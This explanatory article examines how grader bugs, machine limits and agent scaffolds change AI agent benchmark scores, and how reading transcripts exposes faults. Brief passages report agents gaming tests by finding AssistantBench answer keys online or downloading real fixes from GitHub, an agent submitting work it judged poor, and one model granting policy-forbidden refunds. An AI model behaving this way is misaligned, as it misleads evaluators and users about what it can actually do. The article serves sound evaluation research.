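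The largest error was in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Its maintainers provide a command that re-grades stored runs with newer grading code, so that old and new results stay comparable. Some telecom runs use a "solo" mode, in which the agent also operates the customer's tools. The command detects this mode by checking for one agent name. Four stored files came from a closely related agent with a different name, so the command rebuilt the environment without the customer's tools. Every replayed action that needed those tools failed with a warning, but the command still printed a score. The four scores fell by 59 to 82 points, in one case from 99% to 17%.

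Even correct changes to a grader can reorder a leaderboard. When τ²-bench announced fixes to the grading of its banking tasks, Gemini 3 Flash moved from ninth place to a tie for fifth. An update to the airline domain changed the criteria for 14 of the 50 tasks. When Liu applied the new criteria to 800 old runs, 77 results flipped between pass and fail, in both directions.

HAL's maintainers reproduced all three errors that Liu reported and posted warnings within five weeks. In early November, the site still showed the incorrect costs and the Generalist's unchanged airline scores, with a note that the scores were a lower bound. A volunteer's fix for the τ²-bench command had not yet been approved.

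The checks Liu proposes would take little work. A leaderboard could print the share of runs that its grader reached, and "30% accuracy, 51% graded" would have alerted any reader. It could also count each model call once and publish a before-and-after table whenever it re-grades old runs. Liu expects similar errors on other leaderboards because they combine software in the same ways. The audit examined only two leaderboards, but the prediction is reasonable because the audit took just a few days and used only public files. The audit's first version had to be corrected because it overlooked 73 Generalist runs that the grader did reach.

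### How the machine affects the score

The memory and processing power of the computer an agent works on can also change its score. Anthropic noticed that its results on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the official leaderboard, and that as many as 6% of tasks were failing because of faults in its machines. In a follow-up experiment, described in *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic ran the same Claude model in the same scaffold on the same tasks and varied only the memory and processing power. The six settings ranged from no limit to strict enforcement of the benchmark's recommended amounts, where a run was stopped as soon as it exceeded its memory limit.

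Between these two extremes, machine failures fell from 5.8% of tasks to 0.5%, and the score rose by 6 percentage points. Most of the rise came from the extra memory helping the agent solve tasks, rather than from preventing crashes. Raising the limit to three times the recommended amount cut failures to 2.1% but left the score unchanged within the margin of error, because most of the runs that no longer crashed would have given a wrong answer anyway. Above that limit, the score rose by almost 4 points while failures fell by only 1.6.

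A strict memory limit can favour some models over others, perhaps without the tester intending it. In one Terminal-Bench task, which involves fitting a statistical model, some models start by installing a large set of data-science packages. Under a strict limit, the machine then runs out of memory before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and never hit the limit.

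The effect of memory depends on the benchmark. On 227 SWE-bench tasks with ten runs each, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.5 points. As a rule of thumb, Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leads below 3 points unless the testers used matching setups. Anthropic has not rigorously tested models other than its own.

The maintainers of Terminal-Bench have since adopted Anthropic's method in version 4.0. They ran the tasks with plenty of spare time, memory and processing power, then chose limits that would not affect the results. They report fewer timeouts and errors than in version 3.0.

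### Reading the transcripts

None of these errors is visible in a score, so someone had to look at what the agent did or at the records of how the software graded it. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that testers should do this systematically, not only when a score looks odd. "Log analysis" is the paper's term for transcript analysis, which covers the agent's instructions, its actions, the responses from its tools and the grader's decision.

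They demonstrate it on the same airline tasks that HAL uses. They first looked for tasks that almost every agent failed and tasks that stronger models failed more often than weaker ones, since both patterns suggest a fault in the task. Two language models then read each transcript and the expected answer, but not the grader's verdict, and judged whether the agent deserved to pass. Finally, the researchers checked each flagged task by hand. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. Nine had expected answers that contradicted the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions for the simulated customer, and eight had errors in the database or the grading.

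Kirgis and colleagues measured 13 models by pass^5, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of five runs at a task. The average was 20.8% on the full set and 40.0% on the 25 sound tasks, which implies about 1.6% on the faulty ones. Broken tasks would explain such a low score, but the researchers began their search with tasks that agents failed, and removing such tasks raises the average whether or not they are faulty. The support for the higher figure therefore depends on the manual check. The faults also affect Liu's comparison of scaffolds, since at least 16 of its 41 tasks must be among the 25 that Kirgis and colleagues rejected.

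Transcripts can also reveal differences between agents with similar scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly equal pass^5 on the sound tasks. In 13 of those tasks, the simulated customer pushes for something the policy forbids, and GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely as Gemini 2.5 Flash to give in, for example by granting a refund it should have refused.

A benchmark is supposed to predict how an agent will do on other work, so it matters how the agent gets its answers. Some people object that only the outcome matters, and that an agent which finds a shortcut has shown a kind of ability. An agent that found the AssistantBench answers online did show that it can find answer keys, but that ability doesn't help with a customer's question, which has no answer key to find.

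The cost of reading transcripts is a more serious objection. A single transcript can run to a million tokens, and testers may need a model to read it several times while they refine their instructions. They could spend that money on more tasks or more runs. Kirgis and colleagues reply that reading is cheaper than running, because the agent's model processes its growing history at every step, while the model reading the transcript goes through it only a few times. They also think that reading a few transcripts closely is worth more than additional runs. That seems right for a benchmark nobody has inspected, where more runs would only measure the same fault more precisely, but it is less clear for one that testers have already checked thoroughly.

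The models that read transcripts make mistakes too. Suppose agents cheated in 20 of 1,000 runs, and a model catches 18 of them but also wrongly flags 49 (5%) of the 980 honest runs. It flags 67 runs in total, so the apparent cheating rate is 6.7% when the true rate is 2%. If the testers only want examples of cheating, a person can check the 67 and discard the false ones. To estimate how common cheating is, they first have to measure the model's error rates on transcripts that people have labelled. UK AISI recommends this check, with several people labelling when the question is a matter of judgement. Kapoor and colleagues checked a sample of the transcripts that Docent had flagged, which can show how often its flags were wrong but not how many cases it missed.

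Wang and colleagues consider such detectors too unreliable and prefer to find a benchmark's weaknesses before anyone runs an agent on it. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that any designer can foresee every shortcut. The two approaches are compatible. Fixing known weaknesses leaves fewer cases for people to find when they read transcripts, and many of those weaknesses were discovered by reading transcripts.

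Transcript analysis also depends on an accurate record. The τ-bench grader replays the expected actions in the agent's environment to work out the correct final state of the database, and the software adds them to the agent's own list of actions. Liu found such additions in 68% of 2,334 airline records published by HAL. In 58 of them, the agent had used no tools, yet the record showed the complete correct sequence. Cutting off the end of each list does not fully solve the problem, because in some records the grader's actions are in the middle. Liu wants the software to label every action as the agent's, the simulated customer's or the grader's.

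## How tools, prompts and control logic raise a model's score

Even when the tasks, grader and machines have no faults, a model's score depends on its scaffold. The reasons are easiest to see by comparing one model's attempts at the same task in increasingly complex scaffolds.

### One task in three scaffolds

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), a METR paper, includes a task called `munge_data`. The agent must write a Python script that converts data from one layout to another, inferring the conversion rules from example files that show both layouts. The task takes a skilled person about 56 minutes. The runs below are made up for illustration, but the scaffolds are real.

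With a bare prompt, the model gets the instructions and the text of the files, and writes the whole script in one reply without being able to run it. Suppose dates before 2000 follow a different pattern, and only one example shows this. If the model misses the exception, it can't discover the mistake before grading.

An act-and-observe loop, like the one in the SymPy run, provides that chance. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced the standard version, whose name is short for reasoning and acting. Before each action, the model writes a thought, such as a note on what to check next. The thought adds text that the model can use at later steps but doesn't change the environment. On `munge_data`, the model could read the examples, draft a script and run it on the example inputs. One output would not match, and the model could then find the old dates and fix the script.

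Before each action, Triframe, a scaffold built by METR, has the model write a plan in the role of adviser. The model then proposes three commands based on the plan and three without using it, which makes the proposals more varied. Finally, the model rates each proposal twice on a scale from −2 to 2, and the scaffold runs the one with the highest average.

Suppose the draft script has just run without crashing. One proposal is to submit it immediately, which is rated −1 and −2, averaging −1.5. Another is to compare every output with the expected file, which is rated 2 and 1, averaging 1.5. If no other proposal scores higher, Triframe runs the comparison, which reveals the old dates. ReAct would have run whichever command the model wrote first, which might have been the submission. Triframe needs many more model calls per action, however. It also rates the commands before running any of them,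 so if the model has misunderstood the task, its ratings will probably reflect the same mistake.

### Instructions and examples

Older models often used the wrong format when requesting a tool. Kwa and colleagues show a run in which davinci-002, a version of GPT-3, still wrote its commands incorrectly after being reminded of the right syntax. A worked example in the prompt can show a model both the correct format and how to approach a problem. The ReAct prompts contained six worked examples for HotpotQA, a set of trivia questions that each require several facts, and three for FEVER, a fact-checking test.

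Worked examples can also give away part of the solution. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes ReAct's success on AlfWorld, a text game about household chores, to the close resemblance between the worked examples and the test problems rather than to the mixing of thoughts with actions. Changes as trivial as swapping in synonyms affected the results.

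Instructions written for one setting can do harm in another. People mostly use OpenAI's Codex interactively, and its prompt is much more elaborate than those of METR's scaffolds. When METR ran GPT-5 in Codex with no user present, the model often ended by offering further help. METR suspects that working without a conversation is unlike the situations the model was trained on.

### Tools

ReAct's original search tool was deliberately weak, returning the first five sentences of a Wikipedia page, or a list of similar titles if the page did not exist. With this tool, Google's PaLM-540B judged 60.9% of FEVER claims correctly, compared with 56.3% when it only reasoned in writing. On HotpotQA, however, its accuracy was lower with the tool (27.4%) than without it (29.4%).

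Yao and colleagues read 50 wrong HotpotQA answers from ReAct, which let the model search, and 50 from reasoning without search. Invented facts or reasoning appeared in 56% of the failures without search and in none of the ReAct failures. However, 47% of the ReAct failures were reasoning errors, compared with 16% without search, and 23% followed a search that found nothing useful. With ReAct, the model frequently repeated the same thought and action. Combining the two methods gave the best HotpotQA result, 35.1%. If ReAct had no answer after seven steps, the scaffold had the model reason without search 21 times and took the most common answer.

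The details of a tool also affect the score. METR adapted a ready-made version of ReAct that performed very poorly until METR replaced its command tools with ones that shortened long outputs and stopped commands that ran too long. Tools can also let an agent waste resources quickly. In one METR task, the agent may query an unknown function only a limited number of times. In several runs, Claude Opus 4.5 used up most of its queries with an automated script that didn't print the results.

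### Long histories

A scaffold can shorten a long history by truncating it, which means deleting the oldest part. Starace (2026) did this in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, dropping the oldest tool results when the input passed 200,000 tokens. Truncation is simple, but on `munge_data` it could delete the only example with an old date. Compaction, which Codex uses, keeps a summary instead. The summary can preserve early discoveries, but it can also omit details that turn out to matter later.

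OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows how much this choice can matter. The official scaffold for ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of unfamiliar games, deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and cut the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its recent moves and brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again at each step. OpenAI kept the reasoning and compacted the history instead of cutting the oldest messages. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text. These figures combine the two changes, so they don't show how much each contributed.

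### Planning, checking and choosing

ReAct lets the model plan as it goes. In a planner-then-executor scaffold, the model first writes a complete plan without tools, then receives the plan and the tools in a fresh prompt. This can keep the model on track during a long task. But a planner that has not opened the `munge_data` files can plan little more than "read the examples and infer the rules". Starace predicted that this scaffold would do best on tasks that involve reading files, but the experiment did not support this prediction.

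An agent can also stick to a plan for too long. In one METR run, Claude Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan in Claude Code, which encourages to-do lists for long tasks. At the fourth step it recognised that its solution was not very good but submitted it anyway. Triframe partly guards against this because half of its proposed commands are generated without regard to the plan.

Other scaffolds check what the agent has done. In Starace's planner-actor-rater scaffold, the rater reviews progress and either calls for a revision or declares the task finished. Such a review works best when the rater has something to check against, such as the expected outputs in `munge_data`. Kwa and colleagues observed that without tests or similar feedback, agents often could not tell whether their solution was right.

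Rules about retrying help some models more than others. When Kwa and colleagues sorted failed runs by cause, they found that an early version of GPT-4 had repeated failed actions in 12 of 31, so a rule that forced it to try something new might have helped. OpenAI's later o1 repeated failed actions in only 2 of 32 failed runs, but gave up too early in 16. Guo and colleagues describe a trend towards training models to plan, check their work and recover from errors themselves, which leaves less for the scaffold to add. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues report that a scaffold that helps some models can hinder others.

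A scaffold can also have the model write several complete solutions and then choose one, either by majority vote or with a verifier, a model trained to estimate whether a solution is correct. In a 2021 experiment on mathematical word problems, a 6-billion-parameter model wrote 100 solutions to each problem and a verifier picked one. This method beat a 175-billion-parameter model that had no verifier, but it used about 200 times as much computation per problem as generating a single answer. It works only if at least one solution is correct and the verifier picks a correct one.

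Finally, a scaffold can let an agent start helper agents. Claude Code does this to search a codebase or plan the next steps. A helper can read fifty files and return one paragraph, which keeps the main agent's history short. However, the helper may have only the information the main agent gave it, and the main agent won't receive anything the paragraph leaves out.

### METR's experiment of March 2024

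METR tried to measure the combined effect of such improvements, using models that are now old. It collected 195 tasks, including fixing broken servers, building small websites and answering GAIA questions, and allowed 500,000 tokens for each. Its baseline was GPT-4 before OpenAI's post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and use tools. In a basic scaffold with a command line and Python, this model scored 5% (±2 percentage points), even with a worked example in its prompt. The June 2023 release of GPT-4 scored 30% (±6) in the same scaffold.

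METR then kept that release and improved the scaffold. It switched to OpenAI's structured format for tool requests and added tools for editing files, browsing the web and viewing images. In the final version, GPT-4 proposed eight actions at every step, and the scaffold ran the one that a reward model rated highest. The reward model was a copy of GPT-4 that METR fine-tuned on 8,947 human ratings of actions. The score rose 8 points to 38% (±6), but the gain was not statistically significant.

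On these tasks, OpenAI's fine-tuning helped much more than METR's scaffolding, and about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold. METR concluded that assessors should fine-tune a model to follow instructions and act as an agent before they test it. More tentatively, it concluded that a model already competently trained in this way is hard to improve dramatically. METR got a similar result with newer models in February 2026, when neither Claude Code nor Codex did significantly better than METR's own scaffolds.

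The 2024 comparison has several limitations. METR spent only a day or two on the raw model's prompt, so its 5% score is probably too low. The final scaffold depended on a fine-tuned reward model, so even the last 8 points did not come purely from scaffolding. METR also left many obvious techniques untried and expected that substantial improvements were still possible.

A poor scaffold can hide most of what a model can do, while improving one that already works reasonably well may add much less. AutoGPT, a popular open-source scaffold, and the ready-made ReAct both did noticeably worse than METR's basic scaffold with the same model. GPT-4's tenfold range of scores on an easier version of SWE-bench also fits this pattern.

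### Measuring improvements in training compute

Eight points on METR's tasks are not comparable with eight points on another benchmark. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, propose a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a developer trains a model with compute C, and an enhancement such as a new tool raises its performance from p to p*. If reaching p* without the enhancement would take training compute C′, the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C. A gain of 5 means the enhancement improves the score as much as using five times the training compute would.

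One example is chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to reason step by step. On a set of school mathematics problems, it improved the score of the 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM by more than switching to the 540-billion-parameter version did. Google trained both versions on the same amount of text, so the larger one took roughly 540/62, or about 9, times as much compute to train. The prompting therefore helped at least as much as a roughly ninefold increase in training compute.

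Davidson and colleagues worked from published results and ran no experiments. Most of the enhancements they surveyed had a gain above 5 on at least one benchmark, and some were above 20. These numbers are mostly lower bounds, so "5 to 20 times" is a misreading. They also write that enhancements can be worth "one or two orders of magnitude" of training compute, which is probably where the range of 10 to 100 times comes from.

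The gains vary widely between tasks. Toolformer is a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine, a translator and other tools. Its gain was above 20 on benchmarks of mathematics and factual knowledge, but it did not improve significantly in translation. Fine-tuning for such enhancements typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, so many more people can afford to enhance a model than to train one.

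The measure often cannot be calculated for agent scaffolds. A model with no way to run commands cannot repair a server, however long its developer trains it, so no value of C′ exists. Davidson and colleagues could estimate the gain for LATS, a scaffold that searches through a tree of possible actions, because it had been tested on short programming problems that a model without a scaffold can also attempt. GPT-3.5 in LATS beat GPT-4 with a simple prompt. Training GPT-4 had taken an estimated ten times as much compute, so the gain was above 10. LATS also used about 80 times as much computation per problem.

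A large compute-equivalent gain can be misleading, because it may only mean that extra training barely raises scores on that benchmark. The developers of an enhancement may also choose benchmarks that show it at its best. Davidson and colleagues have little confidence in any single estimate, but think the estimates together show the rough size of the effect.

### Revealing an ability or supplying it

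A scaffold can raise a score because it removes an obstacle or because its designer has done part of the task. Both have happened on ARC-AGI-3, where the score depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with people.

ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports results under two scaffolds. The Standard scaffold gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and compacts long histories, using features that the model's developer built for it. GPT-6 Astra's best scores in the two scaffolds come from different settings for how much it reasons before acting. With both scaffolds at the highest setting, it scored 62.7% in the Standard scaffold and 98.6% in the Provider Adapter. With both at the low setting, it scored 17.5% and 98.0%.

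The Provider Adapter adds no information about the games. Its summaries and saved reasoning come from the model's own earlier work, so the higher scores show an ability that the Standard scaffold had hidden. These scores also make OpenAI's result with GPT-5.6 Sol more credible, because ARC Prize ran the tests itself on non-public games. ARC Prize still reports the Standard score because it wants to compare models under identical conditions and believes that an artificial general intelligence should be able to work from visible notes alone.

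ARC Prize has published a scaffold that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves, so its score doesn't measure any model's ability.

Many scaffolds fall between these two. Before the benchmark's launch, ARC Prize hired researchers to build scaffolds around three of the public games, then tried them on the whole public set. One of these scaffolds raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on a variant of one game from 0% to 97.1%, but left its score on another game at 0%. The improvement shows that the model could interpret the screen and carry out the moves once it had a suitable strategy, but the failure on the other game suggests that much of the strategy came from the scaffold and did not suit every game.

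When a scaffold lets the model write and run code, the credit depends on who wrote the useful parts. In a scaffold called PRO-LONG, whose designers supplied a place to run code, GPT-6 Astra wrote its own programs to find routes, handle combat and predict guards' patrols in a maze game. "The Duck", a prize-winning entry described by ARC Prize (2026), has a small open model play every game by writing Python. Its designers deserve somewhat more of the credit because they decided in advance to treat the games as coding problems.

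One way to judge a scaffold is by what its designer knew about the test. Memory, a command line and time to reason help with almost any task, but a hint about a particular game, or a worked example that closely matches the test problem, supplies part of the answer. By this standard, some of ReAct's success on AlfWorld is due to the people who wrote the examples. Feedback on failed attempts also gives the model extra information. METR did not use Reflexion, a scaffold in which the model reflects on a failed attempt and tries again, because METR's tasks allow only one submission. Testers can check their judgement by running the scaffold on tasks its designer has never seen, where any gain from hints should mostly disappear.

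A safety assessor must also ask who could build the scaffold. If the prompt contains an expert's step-by-step plan for an attack, a successful run shows what that expert could do with the model. A novice without the plan might achieve much less with the same model, unless someone publishes the scaffold.

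## Experiments that change only the scaffold

The direct way to measure what a scaffold adds is to run the same model on the same tasks in two or more scaffolds. Researchers published many such experiments in 2026. Some found gaps of more than 20 points between scaffolds, while others found almost no difference. The choice of model cannot fully explain these conflicting results, because Claude Opus 4.5 gained 20 points from Anthropic's scaffold in one experiment and nothing in another.

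### Experiments that found large gaps

Starace tested five models in three scaffolds on the two easier levels of GAIA, a three-level benchmark of simple but tedious questions. The models were Anthropic's Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 (from most to least capable), Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. The scaffolds were ReAct, planner-actor-rater and planner-then-executor. Each agent had three attempts at each of 139 questions. One of Starace's preregistered predictions was that scaffolds would matter less for better models.

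The largest gap between scaffolds was 28 points, on Level 2, where Opus scored 56% in ReAct and 84% in planner-actor-rater. On Level 1, the gap between the best and worst scaffold shrank with capability, from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On Level 2, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, so the prediction that they would shrink with capability failed there.

The 28-point gap depends on how Starace counted unfinished runs. Anthropic's service sometimes returned an error code that the client software could not read, mostly when Opus or Sonnet was working in one of the two planning scaffolds on Level 2. About 18% of Opus's Level 2 runs in planner-actor-rater never finished. The gap is 28 points if these runs are left out and 14 if they count as failures. Leaving them out assumes that they would have succeeded as often as the rest. The error came from a tool that fetches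 web pages, so the unfinished runs may have been on harder questions, in which case the true gap is between the two figures.

ReAct had a browser but lacked the search tool and text editor that the other two scaffolds had, so any comparison with it mixes the effects of the loop and the tools. For Opus, the two planning scaffolds improved on ReAct by nearly the same amount, multiplying the odds of a correct answer by about 3.3 and 3.6. This is consistent with the better tools causing most of the improvement, although two different designs could also happen to help equally.

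The two planning scaffolds had identical tools, so comparing them with each other avoids this problem. Haiku answered 22.6% of the Level 1 questions correctly in planner-then-executor, clearly worse than in planner-actor-rater. Gemini did better in planner-then-executor, scoring 86.0% on Level 2 against 75.2% in planner-actor-rater. Control logic can therefore make a real difference, but which design works better may depend on the model.

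Claude Opus 4.5's results on SWE-bench Pro are a second, less controlled example of a large gap. The position paper by Zhang and colleagues gives the model's score as 45.9% in Scale AI's standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, both taken from a leaderboard kept by Morph, a software vendor. *Auggie tops SWE-Bench Pro* (Joobandi, 2026), a post by a company that sells a competing agent, reports only 49.75% for the same model in Claude Code. *Confucius Code Agent* (2025) cites Anthropic's own documentation for a score of 52.0% in Anthropic's scaffold. The gain over Scale AI's scaffold ranges from 4 to 10 points, depending on the source. The testers may have used different versions, limits or reasoning settings.

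*Confucius Code Agent* also compares its own scaffold with SWE-Agent in the same environment. Scale AI used SWE-Agent for its baseline. Switching from SWE-Agent to the paper's scaffold raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 43.6% to 52.7%, but raised the older Claude Sonnet 4's score only from 42.7% to 45.5%.

Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) report the 20-point gain for Opus 4.5 in *AGENCYBENCH*. Their benchmark consists of long jobs, such as building a board game in five stages, and the score is the share of a job's requirements that the agent meets. They ran six models in three scaffolds on ten of the 32 scenarios.

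| Model | Benchmark's own scaffold | Anthropic's scaffold | OpenAI's scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 50.8 | 71.3 | 47.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.4 | 53.5 | 58.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.3 | 45.9 | 46.9 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 50.5 | 44.6 | 37.7 |
| MiniMax M2 | 45.8 | 54.4 | 43.0 |
| GLM-4.6 | 33.6 | 44.2 | 36.0 |

The other five models gained an average of only 1.8 points from the same switch, so Anthropic's scaffold is not simply better than the benchmark's. But Li and colleagues give no margins of error for these scores, which come from only ten scenarios. A rise of 70 points in each of three scenarios, with no change in the rest, would account for the sixth model's whole gain.

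### Experiments that found small gaps

METR also tested Opus 4.5, in February 2026, and got a very different result. It estimated the model's time horizon in ReAct and in Claude Code. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, at which the agent succeeds half the time. METR then resampled its data at random many times to see how often each scaffold gave the longer time horizon. Claude Code did so in 50.7% of the resamples. GPT-5 in Codex beat GPT-5 in Triframe, METR's own scaffold, in only 14.5%, which favours Triframe but is not statistically significant.

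These percentages show how sure METR can be about which scaffold is better, not the size of the difference. With a split of 50.7%, the best estimate of the difference is about zero, but the test may have been too imprecise to detect a moderate difference in either direction. METR tried to give Claude Code and Codex a fair chance. It read transcripts from tasks on which they did much worse than its own scaffolds, and corrected the score where the grader had rejected a right answer over a stray space or line break. It also gave Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code, which barely changed the result.

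A larger experiment at Shandong University does put limits on the difference. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models on SWE-bench Verified in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. Claude Code sends the model about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions at every step, and mini-SWE-agent sends about 800. Liu and Han cut off internet access because, in 71% of their early runs with DeepSeek and Qwen models, the agent had downloaded the real fix from GitHub.

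Four of the models attempted a set of 445 tasks. On average, Claude Code scored 0.2 points higher than mini-SWE-agent, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2. This interval is narrow enough to be evidence that the two scaffolds are nearly equal on average across these models, rather than just a failure to find a difference. The estimates for individual models are less precise. Liu and Han compared three pairs of scaffolds for each of the four models, and could rule out a difference of more than 5 points in eight of the twelve comparisons.

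Other experiments found similarly small gaps, with less precision:

- Arjmandi (2026), in *Harness or Model?*, compared the makers' own scaffolds with deepagents, a neutral one, on 80 private or recent tasks. Opus 4.8 scored 1.25 points lower in Anthropic's scaffold and GPT-5.5 scored 1.25 points higher in OpenAI's, but the data are also compatible with gaps of 6 or 7 points.
- Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models once each on 50 command-line tasks in three open-source scaffolds. The gaps within a model ranged from 0 to 8 points.
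- *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports tests of three open models in three scaffolds on 642 tasks. Two of the models barely moved, but the third, Inkling, scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in a scaffold called Pi than in the other two.

Upgrading a scaffold does not seem to change scores much either. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a technical report on one of the models in the Shandong experiment, gives the model's scores in four versions of Claude Code. They range from 68.4% to 69.8% on a coding benchmark and from 87.3% to 88.4% on Terminal-Bench.

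### How much a score moves when nothing changes

Some of the reported gaps may be noise. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) ran three models in the four scaffolds that come with τ-bench, on the same 15 retail tasks. The largest gap was for GPT-4o, which scored 0.667 in the tool-calling scaffold and 0.400 in ReAct, a difference of four tasks. When they repeated Claude Sonnet 4.6's test in the tool-calling scaffold with the same setup, its score rose from 0.733 to 0.867, a difference of two tasks. Of the 18 differences between two scaffolds, 12 were no larger than that.

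ReAct was the worst scaffold for all three models on τ-bench, which is harder to attribute to chance. If the four scaffolds were equally good and the three models' results were independent, all three would have the same worst scaffold about one time in 16. This suggests that ReAct may be worse on τ-bench, but 15 tasks are too few to be sure.

Scores on bigger tests vary less between runs, but they still vary. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which researchers ran an unchanged agent on SWE-bench Verified ten times, and the best and worst scores were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points. Even at 1.5, the difference between two single scores would have a standard deviation of 1.5 × √2, or 2.1 points, so a gap of about 4 points or more would appear by chance one time in 20.

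When Liu and Han first ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 445 tasks, its scores in the three scaffolds were within 0.2 points of one another. When they repeated the test, the model scored 3.4 points lower in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenCode, a statistically significant difference. Over both tests, the difference was 1.8 points and no longer significant. A team that had run only the second test would have reported a scaffold effect.

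On the 45 hardest tasks, a median of 13% of results changed from a pass to a fail or the reverse when the same test was repeated without changes. Swapping the scaffold also changed a median of 13%, while swapping the model changed 26%.

Noise is more misleading when a headline reports the largest of many gaps. The 13% figure gives a rough estimate of the effect. If a share f of n tasks flips at random between two tests, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about √(f/n). For 45 tasks that is √(0.13/45), or 5.4 points. Suppose that three scaffolds are equally good, and that seven models each attempt the 45 tasks once in every scaffold. Each model will still have a best and a worst scaffold by luck, and the widest of the seven gaps between best and worst will typically be about 11 points.

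Starace's 28-point gap is also the largest of ten, one for each model at each level, and Starace counted each in three ways. Chance does not explain all of it. Even with the broken runs counted as failures, planner-actor-rater beat ReAct by 14 points for Opus on Level 2, with a 95% interval from 6 to 22. But 28 points is not typical of the experiment; GPT-5.5's gaps were only 4 and 6 points. Starace treats the 6-point gap as borderline evidence of an effect because its interval just excludes zero. This is too generous, because a gap between the best and worst scores can never be negative and will almost always exceed zero even if the scaffolds are equally good.

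### When the weaker scaffold gets in the way

The largest gaps between scaffolds are too large to be noise, and many occur because one scaffold prevented the model from doing the work. Liu and Han cite a comparison of five scaffolds in which one scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. The 54-point difference is not evidence about that scaffold's prompts or control logic.

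Missing tools are a milder form of the same problem, and their effect depends on the task. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed one part of a scaffold at a time, in 176 matched settings with four models. Ready-made tools helped models that were weak at using a command line. Models that were good at it worked effectively without those tools and cost much less to run. This helps explain why mini-SWE-agent, which offers only a command line, performs about as well as Claude Code on SWE-bench Verified. Liu and Han removed the command line from Claude Code in one test and its file-editing tools in another. Each time, the number of the 45 hardest tasks that Claude Opus 5 solved changed by at most one. A missing search tool is harder to replace on GAIA, where many questions require a web search.

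Memory limits have a similar effect. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) gave a model a context window of 20,480 tokens, about a tenth of what Claude Haiku 4.5 can take in, and tested two versions of one scaffold. The first passed on the whole conversation. The second shortened old tool results as the window filled up, and stepped in when the model repeated itself or stalled. The model solved 43 of 169 SWE-bench tasks with the first version and 72 with the second. Fan and colleagues found that managing the history helps more as the window gets smaller, mainly because it keeps the conversation from overflowing.

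The clearest scaffold effect in the Shandong experiment also came from a limit, this time on reply length. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two scaffolds on the 445 tasks. The model's replies sometimes exceeded the maximum length. Claude Code then prompted it to continue, but OpenCode did not, and 34 OpenCode runs ended this way, of which 33 failed. When Liu and Han raised the limit and reran the affected tasks, successful runs rose from 86 to 99 out of 146. The increase is consistent with the limit causing the lower score, but it was not quite statistically significant.

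Switching off the model's reasoning, as Starace did to save money, may also widen the gaps between scaffolds. When Liu and Han turned it off for a smaller Qwen model, its score on the hardest 45 tasks fell by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but rose slightly in Claude Code and OpenCode. This is weak evidence, since 11 points is only five tasks, but it suggests that an elaborate scaffold can partly replace the model's reasoning. If so, Starace's planning scaffolds would help a model less when it reasons normally.

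In the extreme case, one scaffold does the task for the model and the other does not. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues show this with ComtradeBench, where an agent has to download trade records from an unreliable service, remove the duplicates and submit the rest. In the benchmark's original scaffold, ordinary software retried failed downloads, removed duplicates and handled the submission. With this scaffold, all seven models tested submitted identical, perfect data on one task. When the models had to do these steps themselves, four were still perfect, GPT-4o scored 0.4, and GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B scored zero.

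### Models trained in their maker's scaffold

A developer can train a model on transcripts from its own scaffold, which adapts the model to that scaffold's tools and conventions but may make it perform worse with other scaffolds. Liu and Han cite a study in which models fine-tuned on one scaffold's transcripts lost as much as 29 points when run in another, while the base models' scores varied far less.

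It is less clear how much this matters for commercial models. Opus 4.5's gain on AgencyBench is the strongest sign that it does. On *SWE-Nexus* (2026), a benchmark of composed software tasks, Opus 4.8 scores 37.8% in Claude Code and 29.7% in OpenCode. *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports notable improvements when OpenAI's and Anthropic's models moved from mini-SWE-agent to their makers' scaffolds, where they searched and ran code 1.5 to 2 times as much. Neither comparison isolates the effect of training, because Claude Code might be the better scaffold for those tasks with any model. A fairer test would check whether a model gains more from moving to its maker's scaffold than other companies' models do.

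Opus 4.5 passes that test on AgencyBench, but MiniMax M2 and GLM-4.6 also gained 8.6 and 10.6 points in Anthropic's scaffold. Li and colleagues suggest that the developers of these two models may have trained them to work in it, but they had no way to check.

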